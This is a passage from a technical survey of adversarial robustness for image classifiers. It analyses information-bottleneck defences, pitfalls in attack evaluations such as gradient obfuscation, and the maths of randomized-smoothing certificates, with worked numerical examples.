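$$\min_Z\; -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, the second penalizes information about the input, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every image belongs to one of ten equally common classes, the ideal features carry 3.32 bits about the image, which is just enough to identify the class, with none left to encode the background or lighting.

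Neither term can be computed exactly for images, so the trainable versions use bounds. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, set out two of them. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln q(y\mid z) + \beta \ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z)}\Big].$$

An encoder network gives each feature a mean and a standard deviation that depend on the image, then samples the feature from that Gaussian distribution, $p(z\mid x)$. A decoder network turns the features into label probabilities, $q(y\mid z)$. The decoder's average log loss is never less than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known, so reducing it raises a lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$. The second term of the training loss is the KL divergence from $p(z\mid x)$ to $q(z)$, a guess at the overall feature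 distribution that gives each feature mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over images, this term is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, and a bound of this kind is available for any network with known noise. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.81 nats to the term. A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but it carries no information if it has this distribution for every image.

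The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalizes only the information about the image that the label doesn't account for, $I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y)$. It replaces $q(z)$ with a separate Gaussian for each class, $q(z\mid y)$, and replaces $\beta$ with $e^{-\rho}$, so a larger $\rho$ means weaker compression. CEB also fixes every standard deviation at 1, so the penalty for an image is half the squared distance between its mean features and the mean for its class. This pulls images of the same class together.

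### Why compression might help

The argument for robustness is easiest to see in an artificial problem that Korshunova and colleagues borrow from earlier work. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other 100 features are weak, and each is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. The attacker may change every feature by up to 0.6, which can reverse the means of the weak features but can't change the sign of the strong one.

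A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time without an attack and 0.1% of the time with one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. One might expect a network penalized for each bit it keeps to retain the strong feature and drop the hundred weak ones. Korshunova and colleagues found VIB more robust than an ordinary linear classifier on this problem, but only when it sampled its learned features at random. The advantage disappeared when it used their means.

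A network can summarize the weak features in one bit, the sign of their sum, which carries 0.985 bits of information about the label. The strong feature is also a single bit but carries only 0.714 bits about the label. Both carry one bit of information about the input, so at every value of $\beta$ the information bottleneck objective ranks the sign of the sum above the strong feature, even though the attacker can reverse that sign.

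In a second artificial problem, the objective does favour the robust choice. One feature completely determines the label, so it alone supplies the single bit the classifier needs, and it is usually far from the boundary between the classes. The other feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is always within 1 of the boundary. A trained VIB classifier still relied partly on the second feature, and shifting that feature by 1 was enough to fool it. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm and the approximations in the objective, but do not identify which was responsible.

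### Equal information, unequal robustness

A smaller example shows that mutual information does not depend on distance. Suppose eight equally likely inputs sit at positions 1 to 8 on a line, and the attacker can move any input by one position. The labels, in order, are 00001111 in one task and 01010101 in another, and $Z$ equals the label in both.

In both tasks, the features carry 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, and the classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs. The two tasks therefore have the same information bottleneck objective at every $\beta$, and the ideal CEB penalty is zero in both. But the attacker can change the answer for only 25% of the inputs (those at positions 4 and 5) when the labels are 00001111, and for all of them when the labels are 01010101, because every input is then next to one with the other label.

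Rearranging the inputs changes which ones are neighbours but leaves the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ the same, so it can't certify robustness against an attacker who can move an input only a limited distance. A certificate needs a quantity that depends on how far the input moves, such as the divergence between a noisy network's output distributions for two nearby inputs.

### A bottleneck that depends on distance

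Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replace mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC uses kernels, functions that score how similar two values are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical values and nearly 0 for distant ones. If $(X,Z)$ and $(X',Z')$ are independent draws and $k_X$ and $k_Z$ are the kernels, then

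$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \mathbb{E}[k_X k_Z] + \mathbb{E}[k_X]\,\mathbb{E}[k_Z] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{X,Z}\big[\mathbb{E}_{X'}[k_X]\,\mathbb{E}_{Z'}[k_Z]\big].$$

HSIC is high when similar inputs tend to have similar features, and zero when inputs and features are independent. It can be estimated from a batch of images without training a critic. Wang and colleagues train with the usual loss plus the HSIC between the input and each layer, minus the HSIC between the label and each layer.

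Their main theorem limits how far an attack can move the output. It covers a network $h$ with a single numerical output, for two classes. The inputs must be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the functions the network computes must be continuous and bounded. The kernels must be universal, meaning flexible enough to approximate any such function. With the remaining constants collected in $C(r)$, the theorem is

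$$\mathbb{E}\big[|h(X+\delta)-h(X)|\big] \;\le\; \frac{r\,C(r)}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r) \quad\text{for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le r.$$

The proof uses Stein's lemma, which links the average gradient of a function of Gaussian inputs to the covariance between the function and the inputs. If HSIC limits the covariance, it also limits the average gradient and therefore the effect of a small change in the input.

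This is weaker than a limit on the adversarial loss, because the theorem covers a single change $\delta$ chosen once and applied to every input, while a real attacker chooses a different change for each. Suppose a network's output depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but whether increasing each value raises or lowers the output varies at random between images. A single $\delta$ then moves the output about 70 times less, on average, than changes tailored to each image.

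The theorem also gives no number for a particular attack size, because $C(r)$ contains the logarithm of an unspecified quantity. That quantity shrinks to zero with $r$, so $C(r)$ grows without limit as the attack gets smaller.

A companion theorem, which uses the same result on covariances, can't be correct as printed. It says that HSIC is at least a fixed positive multiple of the variance of the output. Suppose the input takes one value with probability $p$ and another otherwise, and the features and output each take two values that change with the input. Let the kernels give 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. If the outputs are 1 and 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, but HSIC is $4p^2(1-p)^2$. As $p$ shrinks, HSIC falls much faster than the variance, so no such multiple exists. The square root of HSIC would be proportional to the variance in this example.

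Although HSIC depends on distance, reducing it can favour the less robust classifier. This happens in the eight-input example with a Gaussian kernel for the inputs, with a standard deviation of two positions, and a kernel for the features that is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. HSIC is 0.134 for the labels 00001111, where the attacker wins on 25% of inputs, and 0.004 for 01010101, where the attacker wins on all of them. The value for the alternating labels is so low because the input kernel is too wide to separate neighbours, which makes the labels appear almost independent of position.

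Wang and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy under standard attacks, including AutoAttack, with and without adversarial training. Their theorems do not explain the improvement.

### MIMIR and disagreement between predictions

*MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies compression to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The network learns to repair images before it learns to classify them. An attack alters an image $x$ to $x+\delta$, and the method removes 75% of the patches. An encoder turns the remaining patches into features $z$, and a decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small multiple of the dependence between $x+\delta$ and $z$, measured in practice by HSIC. The researchers then replace the decoder with a classification layer and use ordinary adversarial training.

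The theoretical support comes from Fano's inequality. Let $F$ be an ordinary classifier that the attack can fool, let $x_{re}$ be the reconstructed image, and let $p_e$ be the probability that $F$ gives different answers for $x+\delta$ and $x_{re}$. Because the reconstruction depends on the altered image only through $z$, the data processing inequality gives, for ten classes,

$$H(F(x+\delta)) - h(p_e) - p_e\log_2 9 \;\le\; I(x+\delta;z).$$

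If the answers for altered images are spread evenly over the ten classes, complete agreement with the answers for their reconstructions requires at least 3.32 bits of information, and 50% agreement requires at least 0.74 bits. With no information, the answers must disagree 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues treat disagreement as a good sign, because a successful reconstruction should restore the answer that the attack changed.

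But $p_e$ measures disagreement between two predictions, not classification error. If the decoder always produces the same grey image, $z$ can carry no information and the two predictions still disagree 90% of the time, although $F$ is right on only 10% of the reconstructions. For $F$ to classify reconstructions of ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, the same inequality requires the features to carry at least 2.54 bits, so compressing them further makes that accuracy impossible.

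Xu and colleagues also derive an approximate upper bound, $I(x+\delta;z) \lesssim H(F(x+\delta)) - 2p_e$. The derivation assumes that almost no information is lost between the features and the predicted class, but a prediction over ten classes carries at most 3.32 bits, far less than is needed to reconstruct a photograph from the features. The proof also applies an inequality for the best possible guess to the particular guess $F(x_{re})$, which may be much worse.

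A separate argument assumes that the attack is independent of the image and splits the information into a useful part and a harmful part, $I(x+\delta;z) = I(x;z) + I(\delta;z)$. Xu and colleagues note that this assumption suits attacks that add the same pattern to every image, but PGD computes its change from the image. The equation can fail even when $x$ and $\delta$ are independent. If they are independent fair bits and $z$ records whether their sum is odd, then $z$ carries no information about either bit alone but 1 bit about the sum.

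The experiments suggest that most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. When Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on unaltered images after the MIMIR stage, accuracy under PGD was between 0% and 0.55% on all three datasets tested. With adversarial training, one small transformer on CIFAR-10 reached 42.3% after ordinary reconstruction training, 46.3% after learning to reconstruct images that had been attacked, and 47.6% with the information penalty added. The penalty therefore accounted for 1.3 of the 5.3 points gained. Making it 100 times larger cut accuracy to 43.2%.

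Xu and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. One adds the information penalty to the loss that PGD maximizes, and the other pushes the features as far as possible from those of the unaltered image. On a larger transformer for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.6% under ordinary PGD, 56.3% under the first adaptive attack and 78.4% under the second. The second attack does not use the label, so it can use its whole perturbation budget on changes that leave the classification correct. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault in earlier evaluations. AutoAttack, which was not designed for this defence, reduced accuracy to 53.2% on a model with the same design and the same PGD accuracy.

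Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) claim in *InfoAT* that a defence can benefit from more information instead of less. They add a term to adversarial training that is meant to raise the information between altered images and their features. They can't compute that information for a single image, so they use the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. This is a poor substitute, because high entropy means that the network is unsure of its answer. If the answer were drawn from those probabilities, more entropy for each image would mean that the answer carried less information about the image, unless the overall mix of answers also changed.

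On CIFAR-10, InfoAT was 4.0 points more accurate than TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, under 20-step PGD, but only 0.08 points more accurate under AutoAttack. InfoAT's accuracy was 57.1% under an adaptive version of PGD that used its own training loss, and 49.7% under AutoAttack. The apparent success of both methods that penalize information and methods that reward it is therefore weak evidence about how information affects robustness.

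### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova and colleagues tested the variational information bottleneck (VIB) and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) without adversarial training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a bottleneck. One of the team, Alexander Alemi, had co-written the paper that introduced VIB and a later one reporting that CEB could beat adversarially trained networks under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. For comparison, the team trained networks of the same structure with no bottleneck or other defence. They trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds.

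On MNIST, the one-step attack made some VIB models look more robust than they were. All models classified more than 98% of unaltered digits correctly, and VIB was far more accurate than the undefended networks under the attack. But some VIB models stayed above 10% accuracy even when the attack could change each pixel by 0.5. By the grey-image argument, the true accuracy at that size can't be above 10% on balanced digits, so the attack must have missed changes that would have caused more errors.

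The team then used 40-step PGD with changes of up to 0.2 and restarted it from new random points. VIB's accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. With changes of up to 0.1, enough restarts made VIB less accurate than the undefended networks. The need for many restarts is evidence of gradient obfuscation, because the gradients from most starting points don't lead to adversarial inputs.

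On CIFAR-10, even the undefended networks looked robust at first. Under a single run of 20-step PGD, some of them beat the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network. The team therefore ran a stronger sequence of attacks, with changes of up to 8/255:

1. The step-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, using the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
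2. The same attack with the loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, again with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
3. MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at different wrong classes in turn, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The undefended networks fell to 0% accuracy. The best CEB model kept 15.8%, but results varied widely between seeds. For this model, the loss was nearly flat in many places around a test image, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. Korshunova and colleagues point out that the bottleneck objective never penalizes an error on an altered image, so nothing in training keeps the decision boundary a given distance from the original image.

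The team left open whether bottlenecks give any robustness at all. Some CEB models did significantly better than the undefended networks under the strongest attack, but the team could not explain why results varied between seeds. Poor starting weights or unstable training may have produced models that really differed in robustness, or the attacks may have failed more often on some models than on others. The attack sequence included no gradient-free attack, so it could not rule out the second explanation, and 15.8% is only an upper limit on that model's true accuracy under attack.

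Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, ran AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, on CIFAR-10 models with changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% for an undefended network, 18.6% for VIB, and 28.7% for their own method, CausalIB. CausalIB adds noise to the features of a VIB model and penalizes the model if different noise draws imply different effects on the output. These results make it less likely that the whole gain comes from gradients that are useless to the attacker, but VIB and CausalIB are both random, so an attack can fail unless it averages over the draws.

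### How a defence can pass the obfuscation tests

Besides the three warning signs described earlier, Athalye and colleagues list two more: random sampling finds adversarial inputs, and allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate. Most of the five signs compare attacks whose order of strength should be known in advance, such as one-step and many-step attacks. If the measured order is wrong, at least one attack is far from the maximum.

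Passing these checks doesn't show that a defence is free of obfuscation, because a defence that weakens every attack can still leave the attacks in the expected order of strength. Hua and colleagues argue that CausalIB is free of obfuscation because it passes four checks, but two of the four are the same comparison between one-step and 20-step attacks. Another check requires the white-box attack to do better than the black-box one. Under PGD, CausalIB passed it by 0.13 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. VIB failed it for the one-step attack, with 41.9% accuracy in the white-box test and 39.4% in the black-box test. AutoAttack reduced CausalIB's accuracy to 7 points below its PGD result.

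Popovic and colleagues found a clearer counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, using adversarial training with changes of up to 4/255. Under 10-step PGD, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy, and one with noise kept 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 noise draws at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, which is 6.4 points below that of the network without noise.

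The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions tested, across two network designs and two attack sizes. The ordinary attacks did not reveal this because noise makes each gradient less accurate but not useless. Ten-step attacks still do better than one-step attacks, partly because errors in successive steps cancel, but they do much worse than attacks that use cleaner gradients.

The result applies directly to VIB and CEB, which also draw random features. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that this may still miss some cases. Plots of the loss can help if they show how it changes with the input, as Korshunova and colleagues' plots do. Xu and colleagues cite smooth plots as evidence that MIMIR doesn't mask gradients, but their plots show how the loss changes with the network's weights. A loss can change smoothly with the weights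 and still give an attacker useless gradients with respect to the image.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Most recent evaluations use AutoAttack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that its results are unlikely to reflect obfuscated gradients because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. This reasonably addresses that failure, but Square Attack is a random search and can also miss adversarial inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the advice of Carlini and colleagues to use adaptive attacks, but measures robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images. AutoAttack isn't adaptive, because it is the same for every defence.

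*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger, adversarially trained teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers on both unaltered and attacked images. It also learns to match the teacher's internal features, which replaces the information bottleneck's compression term. However, this matching doesn't limit how much information the student's features contain, so the loss no longer bounds $I(X;Z)$.

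Takahashi and colleagues added a second teacher trained only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the version in which the student matches both teachers' features raised ordinary accuracy from 83.3% to 84.0%, with accuracy under AutoAttack nearly unchanged at 51.9%. They also removed the attention module, which sets how closely each student layer should resemble each teacher layer. In the original one-teacher method, this left ordinary accuracy the same and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.8% to 51.9%, so the module didn't contribute to robustness in that setting.

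Takahashi and colleagues tested the defence with the one-step attack, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but not with an attack designed for it. This omission is less serious than it would be for VIB or CEB alone, because the student trains on PGD attacks and draws no random features. They also cite research that attributes the robustness to adversarial training and its transfer to distillation. An attack designed for this defence might still lower the 51.9%, but even if it didn't, the result would be poor evidence that compression improves robustness.

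## Certificates from added noise

Mutual information doesn't depend on the distance between inputs, but a defender can get a bound that does by adding random noise to the input. Two photographs that differ slightly produce noisy copies that are hard to tell apart, so a network that receives only noisy copies can't classify the two very differently, whatever its weights are.

### How noise turns distance into divergence

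Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, and $r$ the straight-line distance between them. Before classifying either, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. For a noisy copy $z$ of $x'$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is $(\|z-x\|^2-\|z-x'\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. Averaging over the noise leaves only the squared distance:

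$$D\big(\mathcal N(x',\sigma^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)\big)=\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, two inputs 0.5 apart have a divergence of 0.5 nats once noised, whether they contain ten values or a million. Without noise, the divergence between any two different inputs is infinite.

The data processing inequality also holds for divergences, so processing two random quantities in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the network's answers for $x$ and $x'$ is therefore at most $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Limiting how far the attacker can move the input thus limits how much the probabilities of the answers can change.

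### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier that returns the answer $f$ gives most often on noisy copies of the input. Suppose the top class has probability at least $p_A$ on noisy copies of $x$, and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Then no change smaller than

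$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.282$. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more classes the remaining votes may be split, which helps. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.641 when one rival gets all the other votes and 0.732 when no rival gets more than 5%.

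Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common answer as the label.
2. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count how often that label appears.
3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on $p_A$.
4. Put the bound into the radius formula, or abstain if the bound is 1/2 or less.

The second batch must be fresh because the label was chosen for being the most common in the first, which was partly luck. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 50 copies to choose the label and 1,950 for the count in an ImageNet test.

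The usual confidence bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of $p_A$ at which a count this high would occur with only a chosen small probability. Take 0.1% as that probability. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label, the bound is about 0.867 and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ falls from 0.641 to about 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000 it is about 0.63. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 200 copies in a batch agree, the bound is 0.966 and the radius is 0.91, and 1,950 unanimous copies give 1.35. Each certificate then has a 0.1% chance of resting on a bound that is too high. (The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.)

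### Four radii for the same vote

With two classes, $\sigma=0.5$ and a true top-class probability of 0.9, an attack can change the answer only by lowering that probability to 0.5. There are several ways to calculate how far the input must move for this to happen.

**Pinsker's inequality.** The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality says it is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in nats. For the noisy inputs, this bound is $r/(2\sigma)$, which equals $r$ when $\sigma=0.5$. The vote must fall by 0.4, which requires a change of at least 0.400.

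**KL divergence.** The detour through total variation isn't necessary. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence from the vote at $x'$ to the vote at $x$ is at most $r^2/(2\sigma^2)=2r^2$. For a tied vote this divergence is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=0.511\ \text{nats},$$

the same 0.737 bits that separate a fair coin from a 90% coin. The attacker therefore needs $2r^2\ge 0.511$, or $r\ge 0.505$. Taking the divergence in the other direction gives 0.368 nats and a radius of only 0.429.

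**Exact total variation.** For Gaussian noise, the total variation is $2\Phi(r/(2\sigma))-1$. The two distributions differ by this much in the probability that the noisy copy falls on one side of the plane halfway between $x$ and $x'$, which is the event on which they differ most. Setting the total variation equal to 0.4 gives $\Phi(r)=0.7$ and a radius of 0.524.

**The Neyman–Pearson argument.** Total variation allows a drop of 0.4 from any starting point, but at $r=0.524$ the event that drops this much goes from 0.7 to 0.3, not from 0.9 to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues use the starting point. Among all regions with probability 0.9 around $x$, they look for the one with the lowest probability around $x'$. The best way to build it is to include first the points that are likeliest under $x$ relative to $x'$, and stop at 0.9. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics.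 The ratio of the two Gaussian densities depends only on position along the line from $x$ to $x'$, so the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=0.641$ beyond $x$, at right angles to the line. The probability of the top class at $x'$ is then

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which reaches 0.5 at $r=0.641$.

This region defines the classifier that attains the last radius. The classifier answers A on the near side of the boundary and B on the far side. Noise added to $x$ crosses the boundary 10% of the time. If the attacker moves the input 0.641 straight toward the boundary, the input lands on it and half of its noisy copies fall on each side. Any further move in that direction makes B the more common answer.

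The following table repeats the calculation for a vote of 0.99.

| Argument | Radius at 0.9 | Radius at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| KL divergence | 0.505 | 0.898 |
| Total variation | 0.524 | 0.659 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.641 | 1.163 |

The order of KL divergence and total variation reverses. The winning class's probability can fall by at most 0.5 before the vote is tied, so even for a unanimous vote, the radius here is at most 0.5 from Pinsker's inequality and 0.674 from total variation. The other two radii grow without limit as the vote approaches certainty.

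### Privacy, Rényi and f-divergence certificates

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, which limits how much a random output can reveal about a small change in the data. A mechanism $M$ is differentially private if, for all neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x')\in S]\;\le\; e^{a}\,\Pr[M(x)\in S]+b.$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ are usually written $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In privacy, neighbours are two databases that differ in one person's record. In robustness, they are two images within distance $r$ of each other, and $S$ is the set of noisy copies that the network assigns to a given class.

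In the running example, Gaussian noise satisfies the condition at distance 0.641 with $a=0.821$ and $b=0.273$. Class B has 10% of the vote at $x$, so at $x'$ it has at most $e^{0.821}\times 0.1+0.273=0.5$. The certified radius is therefore 0.641, exactly the Neyman–Pearson radius. With $a=0$, the smallest valid $b$ is the total variation, and the radius is 0.524 again. A privacy certificate can thus be loose or exact, depending on the choice of $a$ and $b$ and how precisely they are calculated. The original privacy analysis, by Lécuyer and colleagues, was sound but loose.

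*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) obtained a larger radius from Rényi divergence, a family of divergences indexed by an order $\alpha$, with KL divergence at $\alpha=1$. The Rényi divergence between two noisy inputs is $\alpha r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Comparing this with the Rényi divergence between a tied vote and a 90% vote gives a radius for each order, and the analyst can keep the largest. In the running example, the best order is about 1.5 and gives a radius of 0.516, slightly larger than the radius from KL divergence.

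All of these are cases of one calculation. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio between two distributions: $D_f(P\|Q)=\mathbb E_Q[f(P/Q)]$. KL divergence uses $u\ln u$ and total variation uses $\tfrac12|u-1|$. Rényi divergence is a simple transformation of an f-divergence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) builds on a result by Dvijotham and colleagues that turns any f-divergence into a certificate. The analyst looks for the vote least favourable to class A among those whose divergence from the original vote is at most the divergence between the noisy inputs. If A still wins that vote, no permitted attack can change the answer.

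Most choices of $f$ give a weaker certificate than the vote probabilities allow, but the hockey-stick divergences, if known at every order, give the best certificate those probabilities allow. For $\beta\ge1$, the divergence of order $\beta$ is the largest value of $P(S)-\beta Q(S)$ over all sets $S$. With $\beta=e^a$, this is the smallest $b$ in the definition of differential privacy. *Position* (2025) groups smoothing certificates into those based on differential privacy, Rényi divergence and worst-case analysis, and finds that worst-case analysis performs best.

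### The error of a single noisy answer

A defender can also skip the vote and return the classifier's answer for one noisy copy. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues call such a classifier robust if nearby inputs produce nearby distributions of answers. From this they bound how much the worst attack can raise the classifier's risk, which is its average loss. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), used Rényi divergence to show that noise from any exponential family, such as the Gaussian, gives this kind of robustness.

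For Gaussian noise, total variation gives a simple bound on the gap between the error with and without an attack. Because the attacker chooses the change before the noise is drawn, an attack within distance $r$ can raise the probability of error on any input, and therefore the average error, by at most $2\Phi(r/(2\sigma))-1$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, the limit is 8.0 percentage points, so a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time without an attack is wrong at most 18.0% of the time under one.

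The Neyman–Pearson argument also lowers this limit, from 18.0% to 14.0%. If $e$ is the error on an input without an attack, an attack raises it to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(e)+r/\sigma)$. This function is concave in $e$, so the same bound holds when $e$ is the average error over all inputs. This certifies the adversarial loss itself without computing a radius for any individual input, although $e$ still has to be estimated from a sample.

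### Why a network can be more robust than its certificate

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius is tight. For any change larger than $R$, some classifier has the same vote probabilities at $x$ but gives a different smoothed answer at $x'$. The proof uses the flat-boundary classifier from the previous example. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

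The bound is tight over all classifiers with the same vote, but a particular classifier may withstand larger changes than its certificate guarantees. Suppose the input is a single number and the classifier answers A whenever the noisy copy is within 0.822 of $x$, and B otherwise. With $\sigma=0.5$ the vote for A is again 0.9, so the certified radius is again 0.641. But this classifier has a boundary on each side of $x$, both farther away than the single flat boundary, and the attacker has to move the input by about 0.82 to tie the vote. More extremely, a classifier could ignore its input and answer A at random 90% of the time. No change to the input would affect its vote, yet its certified radius would still be 0.641.

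A better certificate therefore requires information about the network besides the vote. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius using the original classifier's Lipschitz constant. It also proposes a better confidence interval for problems with many classes. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier, but a radius that uses a Lipschitz constant is only as sound as the value chosen for that constant.

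### Certified accuracy beside attacked accuracy

For a smoothed classifier, accuracy under any valid attack must lie between certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, leave a wide gap between the two. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Unresolved |
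|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 18 points |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 20 points |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 38 points |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 32 points |

At radius 0.5, the adversarial loss of the first model is between 33% and 51%, apart from sampling error. An attack could raise the lower end of this range. The table also shows that a larger $\sigma$ permits larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. A radius of 1.0 is small in everyday terms, since it allows the attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

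Later methods certify more. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare methods on ImageNet, and the highest figure at radius 1.0 is 67.0%. DensePure achieves this using a diffusion model and takes about 36 minutes per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a baseline that needs less compute, with $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of only 0.14. It certified 70.1% of images, but 14.0% of images had a stable answer that was wrong, so its certified accuracy was 56.1%.

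The same paper offers a way to reduce the computation by using a test that needs one pass through the network, instead of 1,950, to decide whether to trust the answer. Choosing the label still takes 50 passes. In the paper, 56.1% of the images passed the test. The guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their answer, so the test can still fail often on a particular type of input.

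*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the certified accuracy of smoothed network-traffic classifiers with their accuracy under attack. The noise level was 0.25, and the attack used PGD against a different model, a set of decision trees, and then transferred the results to the smoothed classifiers. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points on the HIKARI dataset. The paper attributes the size of the gap to the confidence bound, which was computed from only 200 noisy copies of each input.

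The small number of copies matters because, at 99.9% confidence, 200 unanimous copies with this noise certify a radius of at most 0.46. The two figures also measure different things. The attacked figure covers only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, while initial mistakes and abstentions count as failures in the certified figure. If a model is right on 80% of inputs and the attack changes none of its answers, the first figure is 100% and the second can't exceed 80%. A transferred attack is also a weak test. A white-box attacker would average gradients over many noise draws, as the attack that exposed Parametric Noise Injection did.

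The norms also differ. The attacker could change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, but the certificate covered only changes within a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon$, which is a smaller set. The attack could therefore have pushed accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting the theorem, which is why the paper describes the comparison as a consistency check. The comparison can't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from the worst-case assumption, the sampling or the weakness of the attack.

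Artificial data allow a cleaner comparison. For classes with known Gaussian distributions, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that their classifier, which uses no noise, has a certified accuracy close to its accuracy under PGD. Its certificate uses the exact shape of the decision boundaries, which isn't available from a vote over noisy copies.

### Defences with several noisy steps

Some defences adjust their processing to each input, for example by finding the important part of an image and classifying only that part. Ordinary smoothing doesn't cover these defences. One earlier method chose the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each test input, which isn't sound when only the final vote is certified. The proof compares noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ with the same $\sigma$, but the attacker's change may make the defence choose a different $\sigma$.

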